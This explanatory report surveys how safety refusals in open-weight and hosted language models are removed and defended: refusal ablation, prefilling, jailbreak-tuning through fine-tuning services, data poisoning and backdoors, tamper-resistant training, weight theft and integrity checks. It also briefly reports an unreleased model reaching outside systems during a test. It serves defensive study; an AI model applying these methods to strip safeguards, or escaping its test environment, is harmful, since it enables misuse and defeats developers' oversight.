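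Developers have options between fully releasing a model and withholding it. MITRE's advice to limit release is the bluntest. A developer can also open a model in stages, first to a small group of testers or through a fine-tuning API, and watch how people use it. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using an API this way would want to leave the training data unrestricted, to see realistic misuse before releasing the weights. A developer can also give users most of a model's layers and keep the rest on its own servers. However, attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and the two parts have to exchange data for every token, which makes the model slow. Both approaches give the developer information and time, but neither offers any protection once the full weights are public.

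### How many altered models there are

Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. These outnumbered models whose makers had removed refusals in other ways. NPR attributes the growth partly to new software that automates the edit, which used to require a specialist.

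The count covers uploads, so it doesn't show how many people use the models or for what. A few popular files may account for most of the use, and many of the 6,000 are probably near-copies of one another. Nobody can observe the use directly, and NPR found only anecdotes. In one, a cybercrime forum user who wanted to make scam calls asked how to get around a model's guardrails, and another user recommended software for removing refusals. Evidence of harm is stronger for image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

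A pilot test in July 2026 gives some idea of how altered language models behave. The testers sent 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, requests for help with terrorism. They worded each request in three ways: with a harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, and as research. They asked only once and did not use a jailbreak. Of the nearly 2,500 answers they graded, 57% were full refusals. Two of the models were public copies whose makers had deliberately removed the safety training, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

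Two altered models are a small sample, and compliance does not show that an answer was accurate. The unaltered models were also open to considerable misuse. Across the whole test, stating a research purpose raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Ordinary safety training makes the current weights, θ, produce refusals. Tamper-resistant training also considers the weights that an attacker could reach by starting from θ. One of the best-known methods is TAR, which held up best in the experiment by Che and colleagues but left the model barely able to hold a conversation. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, set out how it works. In simplified form, TAR looks for weights that make this sum as small as possible:

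harm(attack(θ)) + λ × damage(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated fine-tuning attack. The first term measures how much more likely the attacked model is to give a harmful answer than a refusal. The second measures how much the defence has damaged the model's handling of harmless text, and λ sets how much that damage counts.

In each round, the training program simulates a fine-tuning attack on the model, measures the result and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. After many rounds, a fine-tuning attack should not easily make the model comply with harmful requests. The second term in the training objective preserves the model's general abilities, since training could otherwise make the model hard to misuse by leaving it unable to write.

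SEAM, a second method that Kuo and colleagues describe, lets the attack go ahead but makes it ruin the model. It arranges the weights so that the changes that improve harmful answers are roughly opposite to those that improve ordinary answers. Each step towards harmful help would therefore reduce the model's general ability, and the attacker would end up with a model that no longer refuses but is of little use.

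Both methods prepare the model for particular attacks. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have so far trained models against only a narrow class of tampering, and that defences perform much better in the papers that introduce them than in later tests by others. The original papers often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. In outside tests of the same kinds of defence, the best last for several hundred training steps.

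Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack lasting thousands of training steps could take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so even a defence that held for that long might not deter anyone. They are unsure whether obtaining suitable training data would be a real obstacle.

### Twenty-one models, nine attacks

The results conflict partly because each research group chose its own attacks and measure of success. *TamperBench* applied the same nine attacks to 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Six attacks fine-tuned the model on harmful examples in different ways, two fine-tuned it on harmless ones, and one interfered with its activations. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B to which other researchers had added a defence.

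For each combination of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 variants and kept the most harmful one that lowered the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. The limit matters because an attacker gains little from a compliant model that has lost its abilities. Without the limit, the most "harmful" version of one model scored 18% on the test, down from 59%.

Answers were scored for harmfulness from 0 to 1. Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under the attack that was most effective against it, which was jailbreak-tuning for 14 of them. In a smaller trial, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters scored 0.86 to 0.93, so there was no sign that size protects a model.

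The defended versions did hardly better than the ordinary ones. TAR made the largest improvement, reducing the worst score by 0.12. But even before any attack, the TAR model got only about 18% on the ability test, compared with about 45% for the same model without the defence. Some of that drop came from answers that didn't follow the required format, but most came from wrong answers.

The researchers also applied seven published defences themselves, each to three models. None withstood all the attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Some did well against a deliberately weakened attack that used little training and few harmful examples. One defence, tuned for that attack, held a model's harmfulness score to 0.07, compared with 0.56 without the defence. The researchers tuned two defences this way, and every version of both allowed scores of at least 0.82 against a full-strength attack.

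A defence that stops only weak attacks could still help a company that fine-tunes a model on harmless data and wants the model to keep refusing harmful requests. One of the defended Llama models, for example, averaged 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning, while the undefended model averaged 0.35. Both averaged 0.85 under the malicious attacks.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, measured models throughout an attack instead of only at the end. Their tests concerned hazardous knowledge of biology, not refusal. At each checkpoint t they calculated

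score(t) = safety(t) × ability(t)

and added up the scores over the whole attack. Safety is the share of questions on hazardous biology that the model gets wrong. A model that gets everything wrong would therefore look perfectly safe, and multiplying by ability corrects for this. The TAR model had a safety score of 0.917 but an ability score of 0.144, and it came last of eleven models. An ordinary small model from Microsoft, with no special defence, came first. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully selected, largely synthetic training data may be the reason, though they did not test this.

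### Attacks the defences were not built for

TAR and SEAM protect models against fine-tuning, but an attacker can remove refusals without training. Kuo and colleagues tested both defences against refusal ablation and against prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. Neither attack is new, and both need fewer resources than fine-tuning, but nobody had systematically tried them on these defences. Across three sets of harmful requests, the attacks raised the success rate against defended models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

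The table shows the share of harmful requests for which refusal ablation succeeded on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with and without SEAM.

| Set of requests | Ordinary model, unedited | Ordinary model, ablated | SEAM model, unedited | SEAM model, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% | 85% | 2% | 73% |
| AdvBench | 5% | 97% | 0% | 96% |
| HarmBench | 7% | 97% | 1% | 93% |

Before the ablation attack, the model defended with SEAM appeared safer than the undefended one and gave almost no harmful answers. After the attack, it was nearly as compliant as the undefended model. SEAM penalises training the model towards harm, and ablation doesn't trigger that penalty because it involves no training.

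TAR held up better. On BeaverTails, ablation raised the attack success rate only from 5% to 26%. But other researchers found that TAR heavily damaged the model's abilities, so this result may not count in its favour.

These figures are a high estimate of an attacker's success, because Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of many versions of the edit worked on it. But a small selection of the most promising versions achieved most of the full success rate, so an attacker who tried only those would still have done well.

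*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, another study of open-weight safeguards, reached the same conclusion with different models. It tested three, including one with a self-destructive safeguard similar in purpose to SEAM and another, SafeLM, whose developers had built safety into pre-training. The researchers attacked the models with refusal ablation and with a malicious system prompt combined with prefilling. These attacks need fewer resources than the harmful fine-tuning the safeguards were meant to resist, yet they made harmful answers substantially more common.

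The clearest problem that classification causes for defenders comes from researchers defining the threat as harmful fine-tuning. They built defences against it and measured success by how much fine-tuning a model could withstand, but their definition left out a method that achieves the same result for less money. NIST's term, "fine-tuning circumvention", has the same gap, so a developer could defend its model perfectly against that threat and still publish a model whose refusals anyone can delete.

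The designers of these defences would have done better to work from MITRE's jailbreak entry, which defines the attack by its result. A defence meant to prevent that result has to cover every way of producing it, including the easiest.

Kuo and colleagues propose repairing these defences by adding ablation to the attacks the model faces in training. This reduced the success of ablation, prefilling and the two combined by 10 to 20%, a modest improvement. The repaired defences still have the same weakness, because the added training prepares the model for only one more known attack.

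### Leaving the knowledge out

Tamper-resistant training tries to block access to knowledge that a model already has. Filtering the pre-training data keeps the model from learning that knowledge, which is why O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood further training for much longer.

Filtering also takes fairly little computing power. O'Brien and colleagues' method used less than 1% of the amount needed to train the model. It was quick partly because it was crude, and it removed many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones. A developer who discovers a mistake in the filter only after training may have to train the model again.

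Casper and colleagues conclude from research so far that filtering training data works best when it removes a whole scientific or technical field. It has not produced lasting safeguards against general tendencies such as toxicity, or against knowledge of narrower scientific topics. Data selection has also failed to make models durably refuse harmful requests. The result for SafeLM fits this pattern, since its pre-training aimed to instil good behaviour rather than leave out a subject.

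The evidence also varies between models. Casper and colleagues report that a form of data filtering had little effect when OpenAI tested it on gpt-oss. They think the details of how a developer filters may matter a great deal. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed, which makes the conflicting results hard to compare.

Filtering is harder for cybersecurity than for biology. A developer can leave out much of the knowledge a biological weapon requires and still have a good general assistant, but attacking a computer system takes largely the same knowledge as defending one. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. For now, filtering offers the least protection in cybersecurity, where open models have advanced most visibly.

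A model that can search the web may also find and use information that its developer filtered out of its training data, since even the filtered models could use a passage placed in the prompt. Human experts are better than laypeople at finding specialised information online, so a model without knowledge of the field might search less effectively. However, Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

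### Attacking one's own model before release

If a developer can't make refusals last, it can at least find out how dangerous the model would be without them. In a worst-case fine-tuning test, the developer trains a copy of its model to be as harmful as possible and measures what the copy can do. Because the developer assumes that the safeguards will fail, the result doesn't depend on how strong they are.

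In 2025, before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues at the company trained versions of the model to maximize their capabilities in biology and cybersecurity. Even these versions did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had placed below its high-risk threshold. In biology, they were at most slightly more capable than existing open models. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

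Other developers have not visibly followed. Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports for ten popular open-weight model families from 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3.

| Safeguard | Model families whose reports mention it |
|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Training for tamper resistance | 0 of 10 |
| Tests of the model under tampering | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
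| Release in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Ways of tracing copies and their origins | 0 of 10 |

A developer may have used a safeguard without mentioning it, so the table shows what companies disclose. In several of the six cases, the report devotes only a few sentences to data selection. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues still knew of no frontier open-weight model besides gpt-oss whose developer had reported harmful fine-tuning before release.

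The result of a worst-case test depends on how strong the attack is. OpenAI has more expertise and computing power than most criminals, which makes its estimate cautious. But attackers have years to work on a published model, and they can use methods that did not exist when the developer tested it. Comparisons with other models also become outdated, because a result such as "no better than what is already available" describes only the time of the test, while the weights remain in circulation.

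Developers should also test attacks that take less effort. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends testing at the level of prompts, internal activations and weights before release. These tests would measure how much effort it takes to remove the safeguards, which OpenAI's test does not. A developer needs to know both this and how much harm the model could do without them. If an attacker can remove the refusals in minutes but the model can do little harm without them, publishing the weights may be reasonable. If the model could do great harm, the developer would need far stronger evidence of tamper resistance than any defence has yet provided.

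The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for safety measures that withstand fine-tuning attacks. The developer of a hosted model can meet this request partly by screening what customers upload, but for an open-weight model only measures built into the weights count. The code gives fine-tuning attacks only as an example of the pressure that safeguards should withstand, but the phrase could cause the same trouble as NIST's term if a developer took it as the complete list. The code also doesn't specify how much fine-tuning a safeguard has to survive. Evidence from *TamperBench* suggests that a strict reading would be very hard for any current open-weight model to satisfy.

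### The argument that the added risk is small

Whether publishing a model makes the world more dangerous depends on the marginal risk, the difference between the harm that would occur with the release and the harm that would occur without it. Showing that people can remove the model's refusals is not enough to establish this risk, because a criminal who can't get one open model may use another, jailbreak a hosted chatbot or search the web. Casper and colleagues, who take the risks of open weights seriously, say it is unclear how much risk these models add compared with closed ones.

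The argument is strongest while open models trail closed ones. Companies and governments then have some months to find and repair weaknesses using a closed model before an open model matches its ability.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag between open and closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

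Other estimates are somewhat longer. The research organisation Epoch AI calculates an average delay of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general ability. For cyberattacks, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places the best open model, GLM-5.3, further behind. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a delay of four to seven months on the institute's own tests of hacking ability, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

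| Source | What it compares | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open model, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, best American open model, December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking ability, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking ability, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

All of these compare open models with closed ones that outsiders can use or test. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the real delay longer.

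Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, defends the view that open models add less risk than many people fear. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a closed model with such strong hacking abilities that some commentators expected a disaster if its weights leaked. Lambert argued that a leak would have accelerated existing trends and led to more security incidents, but would not have created a new kind of danger. He judged that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had since reached the same level. More than a month later, there was little public evidence that much had changed.

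He wrote this before a wave of critical software vulnerabilities became public in October. Afterwards he largely stood by the argument but said he was nervous about it, and he doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive period of repairs ahead. The vulnerabilities do not settle whether he was right, because both attackers and defenders now use AI to find flaws, and closed models can find them too.

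### What open weights are good for

Restricting releases would also have drawbacks. AISI points out that people can run open models without sending data to a provider and adapt them to particular tasks. A provider can't change or withdraw an open model that a hospital or government office relies on. Open models can be much cheaper, too. One long simulated cyberattack cost AISI about $85 with either of two Claude models, while the estimated costs were $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

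Safety research also depends on open weights. Much of what researchers know about refusal, including the findings of Arditi and colleagues and the results of every tamper-resistance test described above, comes from models they could download, inspect and modify.

Even models without refusals have legitimate uses. NPR mentions cybersecurity research and police simulations of possible terrorist attacks. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, objects on principle to a few companies deciding what an AI may talk about. He told NPR that letting only the powerful have unrestricted models would "lock in power structures forever". Casper and colleagues, who are not calling for models without safeguards, also warn that keeping some models closed could concentrate a great deal of power.

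### Replies to the marginal-risk argument

The delay measures only capability, but a criminal also needs a model that will comply. A hosted model may be three months ahead and still give a criminal less help, because the model refuses or the provider filters the request or closes the account. Some of the leading hosted models resisted every jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests. When AISI tested open models on hacking tasks, safeguards did little to stop them from helping. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but complied when the request was repeated. For a misuser, the best open model may therefore already be the most capable assistant available. This argument gets stronger as hosted models become better protected.

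The danger from open models can also grow while the delay stays steady, because they reach what closed models could do a few months before, and closed models keep improving. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap in hacking ability has broadly held since July, but that the openly available abilities have increased. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. If a level of ability is dangerous without safeguards, the delay only determines when it becomes available without them.

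AISI therefore treats the delay as preparation time, which helps only if defenders use it. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, shows how attackers could exploit a slow response. Makers of open-source software often publish the code that repairs a flaw before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such published repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders had already found and fixed these flaws but were too slow in getting the updates to users.

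Lambert draws a milder conclusion from the same experiment, arguing that a working attack on Firefox is one step among several, since the criminal still has to set up a website and get people to visit it. That does limit what the experiment shows, but it does not mean the remaining steps are difficult, and criminals routinely lured people to websites before they had AI.

The delay between frontier models and open models offers no protection against some harms, such as fraudulent emails and abusive images, because open models that can produce them have been available for years. For the same reason, withholding one more model would do little to prevent these harms. The case for restricting a release is strongest where the new model can do something harmful that no open model could do before.

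Any developer could argue, perhaps correctly, that its model adds little to what others have published. If they all release models on this basis, the most capable open model keeps improving in small steps. A worst-case test that compares a model only with existing open models can miss this cumulative increase, so it should also include a fixed threshold of danger, as OpenAI's comparison with o3 indirectly did.

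Finally, a developer cannot undo the release of a model it later finds dangerous, and none of the defences tested so far would keep the model's refusals in place. Withholding a harmless model is easier to correct, because the developer can still publish it later, though some months of research and use are lost.

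## Defending models whose weights stay private

Even when a developer keeps its weights on its own servers, a thief can copy them, a customer can change them through a fine-tuning API, and an insider or intruder can alter the copy that serves users. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that the release or unauthorised modification of weights may remove "any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model".

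### Theft

Someone who steals the weights of a closed model is in the same position as someone who downloads an open one, and theft may be worse than a planned release. A developer that intends to publish a model has reason to leave out dangerous knowledge and test what the model could do without refusals. A developer of a closed model may have relied instead on filters and monitoring, which don't apply to a stolen copy. But a thief may keep the copy secret, and then fewer people could misuse it.

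In the 2024 RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attackers a developer should be able to stop. Developers often use these levels to describe their protection against theft.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
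| SL4 | The most capable state hacking agencies, in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The same agencies, when the weights are a top priority |

*Securing AI Model Weights* identifies 38 distinct attack methods and estimates how feasible each is for different kinds of attackers, according to a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The highest security level, SL5, is a goal that the field is still working out. The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a standard for AI data centres, appeared only in 2026. It describes SL5 as a level that "could plausibly thwart" attackers whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge.

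Weights form a single digital object, which helps defenders. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them with research know-how, which is spread across code, documents and people's memories and can leak in a brief conversation. A developer can keep weights in a few places and guard each one, though not all developers do. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions weights on researchers' laptops but predicts that developers will increasingly confine them to data centres.

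In October 2024, Anthropic planned controls including approval by several people before anyone gets access to the weights, access that expires, and research tools that work without direct access, according to its record of safety policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). It also planned to plant fake weights so that any attempt to access them would reveal an intrusion.

### What developers commit to in 2026

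METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with published policies on severe risks in 2025. Such policies usually tie the level of protection to what a model can do. Google's April 2026 policy recommends the following levels.

| What the model can do | Recommended security level |
|---|---|
| Help actors with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ |
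| Give enough help with major cyberattacks to cause severe harm | 2+ |
| Change people's beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe harm | 2+ |
| Speed up AI development substantially | 3 |
| Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | 4 |

Google added Level 2+, which extends RAND's SL2 with measures such as background checks and a 24-hour response team to protect against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

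Google considers 2+ enough for weapons partly because the people a model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it. This assumes that the thief and the user are the same, but a skilled group could steal the weights and publish them, so that users would not need to steal them. Google accepts that a leak at this level could be "highly damaging", so its choice of 2+ depends heavily on how likely such a group is to publish.

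Google follows RAND's goals for each level but not its list of specific measures, which RAND says is not a complete standard. Two companies at "level 3" could therefore have different controls. Google may also accept weaker security if other public models have similar abilities and less protection, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include security controls and filters. It recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, or that could automate AI research. Anthropic does not commit to reaching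 that level on its own.

An earlier version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not implement the required protections. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company now argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because it might fall behind if it kept them alone, which it thinks would be bad for safety. This argument resembles the marginal-risk argument for open weights. It is strongest if thieves could get an equally capable model from a less careful company. If Anthropic's model is the most capable, other companies' weak security does little to reduce the harm from stealing it.

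Insiders are particularly hard to defend against because they already have some of the access a thief needs. In May 2025, Anthropic amended its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the threats it covers. Its 2026 recommendations for the most capable models go much further, with controls on everyone, including the chief executive.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capability, and during development for a model with "Critical" capability. High capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement also triggers security controls, according to the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework to show how its practices fit new Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026).

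OpenAI's requirements may soon change again. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the *Preparedness Framework* and restricting permissions and network access in its research systems. An unreleased model had reached outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test. The incident shows why a developer might also have to guard against its own models, although it was not a theft of weights. Google's framework already includes a model copying itself out of the company among the risks that security should prevent.

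### Fine-tuning through a provider

A provider that offers fine-tuning deliberately lets customers change a model's weights, so it cannot defend the model by denying them access. It can still intervene at each stage, because it holds the customer's training examples, runs the training, stores the resulting model and delivers every answer.

Before training, a classifier can check the uploaded examples for harmful content. It will miss some attacks, because examples that look harmless individually can together weaken a model's refusals. It will also flag honest customers. Suppose 10 of 10,000 training jobs are malicious, and the classifier catches nine of them but also flags 2% of the honest jobs. Only nine of the roughly 209 flagged jobs are then malicious, so the provider would do better to treat a flag as a reason for closer testing than as proof of abuse.

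During training, the provider can mix in its own examples of refusal. The training program then tries to minimise

error on the customer's examples + λ × error on the refusal examples

where λ sets how much the refusals count. Without the second term, the program has no reason to preserve refusals while it fits the customer's data, which helps explain how harmless fine-tuning can erode them. A customer can't remove the provider's examples, whereas someone training a downloaded model would simply leave them out. But the choice of λ involves a compromise. If λ is too small, harmful examples can still outweigh the refusals, and if it is too large, the model may refuse ordinary requests or learn the customer's task badly. The method is probably better at preventing accidents than at stopping a determined attacker.

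After training, the provider can send the tuned model a set of harmful requests and withhold the model if it answers too many. This test can work even when the training data looked harmless, but it can miss a backdoor the customer trained into the model. The provider can reduce this risk by writing some test requests in the wording and format of the customer's training examples, which it has on file.

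Once the customer starts using the model, the provider can filter its answers, watch for suspicious patterns, delete the model and close the account. Filtering answers is especially useful because fine-tuning the model doesn't change the filter. But the filter still has to recognise harmful text, and Zhu and colleagues got disguised requests past some of the best classifiers in use.

In early 2025, fine-tuning through the main commercial services could remove a model's safeguards. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso et al., 2025), an interim report on the research that became *Jailbreak-Tuning*, tested the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune, along with an open-weight model from DeepSeek. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost every harmful request, and none scored above 6% for harmfulness. Afterwards, they rarely refused, and all scored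 above 80%. The companies differed in how strictly they checked training data, but none of their checks prevented the attack.

Murphy and colleagues concluded that even a simple filter on the answers would have protected the hosted models against the attacks they used. They cautioned that these attacks were fairly primitive and that nobody knew how to guarantee safety against better ones. They advised developers to assess every model that customers can fine-tune as if it would refuse nothing.

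Filtering has changed most clearly since then, with Anthropic and OpenAI adding new layers later in 2025. Anthropic now plans to maintain classifiers for chemical and biological weapons that are at least as robust as its first ones. If a provider also applies such filters to models its customers have tuned, the filters offer the kind of protection that *Illusory Safety* called for, at least on the subjects they cover.

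There is less public evidence that the fine-tuning services themselves have improved. In the full study, published in July 2025, fine-tuning still removed safeguards from newer models such as GPT-4.1. Google's 2026 list of possible safeguards for deployed models contains safety training, monitoring, account moderation, jailbreak detection, user verification and bug bounties. Anthropic's summary of its protections is similar. Neither includes checking customers' training data or testing the resulting models, although either company may do both.

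A provider can also limit the damage by offering only its weaker models for fine-tuning. In February 2025, the strongest Claude model that customers could fine-tune was Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of a family released the year before. An attacker who removed its refusals would have had a much weaker assistant than Anthropic's best.

### Changes to the copy in use

A company insider, or an intruder with a stolen password, might replace a deployed model's weights. RAND compares this to altering source code and warns that the model may then misbehave in ways that are hard to detect.

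Every server that runs a model has to read its weights, but few people or programs need to change them. A company can therefore reserve write permission for a single release process and require a second person to approve each new version. The ATLAS advice on access to stored models is well suited to this case, although it could not help against a criminal with a private copy.

To detect a change that gets through anyway, the company can record a hash of the approved file. Before loading the model, the server computes the hash H of its own file and checks whether

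H(file on the server) = H(approved file)

An intruder who can overwrite both the file and its recorded hash will pass this check, so the company should store the hash where the people who handle the weights can't edit it. If the company hashes only the weights, the check will miss a changed chat template, system prompt or adapter. It will also miss bits that flip in memory after loading, because they don't alter the file.

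A digital signature lets outsiders run a similar check. The developer uses a secret private key to compute the signature from the file's hash. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file.

A provenance record adds the file's history, including the model it came from, the data and code that went into it, and who approved it. Anthropic planned to require such records for software packages. They matter even more for models, because every fine-tuning or quantisation produces a new file that the original signature does not cover. A useful record therefore gives the hash of the earlier model, the change, and the hash of the result.

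None of this shows that a model is safe. A valid signature proves who signed a file and that the file has not changed since. The hobbyist who openly publishes an "uncensored" model can validly sign it. A reputable developer could also sign a model without knowing that somebody had poisoned its training data, or that the developer's own last round of fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals.

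Signatures can support safety claims if testers sign their results too. A tester might sign a statement that the model with a particular hash answered 3 of 500 harmful requests. A company that downloads the model can then confirm that the result applies to its copy and not to an earlier version. The company still has to trust the tester and the choice of requests.

An insider who is allowed to change the weights is harder to catch, because a harmful version may go through the normal process and receive a genuine signature. Google's measures for level 2+ may include a review of training data for signs of tampering. Anthropic plans to log all critical steps in its AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by insiders, and training that departs from the published principles for its models.

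### Using somebody else's model

Most companies that deploy a model did not train it, so they first need to check where it came from. They should get the hash or public key from the original developer's site, since an impostor can publish a matching hash beside a fake download. If a company uses a quantised version or an adapter made by someone else, it has to check that supplier as well.

The company should then test the model's refusals itself and repeat the tests after every fine-tune, using the same requests so the results are comparable. If a model refuses all n requests in a random sample, the true rate of harmful answers to requests of that kind is probably below 3/n, with about 95% confidence. Thirty refusals are therefore compatible with a rate of up to 10%, and 300 with a rate of up to 1%. Even 300 refusals would be little evidence that the model has no backdoor. The tests should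 also include harmless requests, since fine-tuning can make a model refuse too much.

Filters should run outside the model, under separate permissions, so that someone who can replace the weights can't also switch off the filters. They provide a second line of defence when a fine-tune goes wrong, and the company can update them in hours without retraining the model.

After an incident, the company should record whether the attacker or fault reached the model through a prompt, a fine-tuning service, the company's own training, a downloaded component, write access to the stored files or a stolen copy. Labels from NIST or ATLAS can supplement this information but not replace it. The record should also include the hashes of the model's files and the version of the filter in use at the time.

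### When an assistant stops refusing

Suppose an insurance company has fine-tuned an open-weight model on its letters and runs it as a customer assistant. An employee then finds that the assistant has explained to a user how to forge medical bills.

The company should take the assistant offline, then save the logs and files before anyone restarts the server. A restart could erase the only evidence of a fault in memory. Staff can then resend the user's request to an isolated copy of the system, in plain words and in a new conversation. They should do this perhaps 20 times, because the model's output is partly random.

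| What staff observe | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| The assistant refuses the plain request but answers the user's full conversation, and so does the developer's original model | A prompt jailbreak |
| The assistant refuses the plain request but answers the full conversation, which the original model refuses | Weakened refusals or a backdoor in the company's copy |
| The assistant answers the plain request, and its files differ from the approved ones | A change to the stored model, template or system prompt |
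| The assistant answers the plain request, its files match, and the model refused before the company fine-tuned it | The company's own fine-tuning |
| The assistant answers the plain request, its files match, and the model already complied before fine-tuning | The model the company downloaded |
| The assistant answers the plain request until the server restarts, then refuses | A fault in memory |

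In this example, the assistant answers 14 of the 20 plain requests, so the user did not need a clever prompt. The hashes all match the approved version, which went into service the evening before. Staff send the same 20 requests to the model from before fine-tuning, and it refuses them all. The company's own fine-tuning is therefore the likely cause, and the incident looked sudden only because the new version had been in service for only a few hours.

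Someone may still have planted harmful examples among the letters. Staff can investigate by checking who added to the training data and when. In the meantime, the company can go back to the previous version. Before it releases another, it should add examples of refusal to the training data and run safety tests, since it evidently skipped them or they missed the problem last time.

If the company had rented a hosted model instead, it could not have compared the weights. It would have had to ask the provider whether the model had changed, and run the same requests on an earlier version if the provider still offered one.
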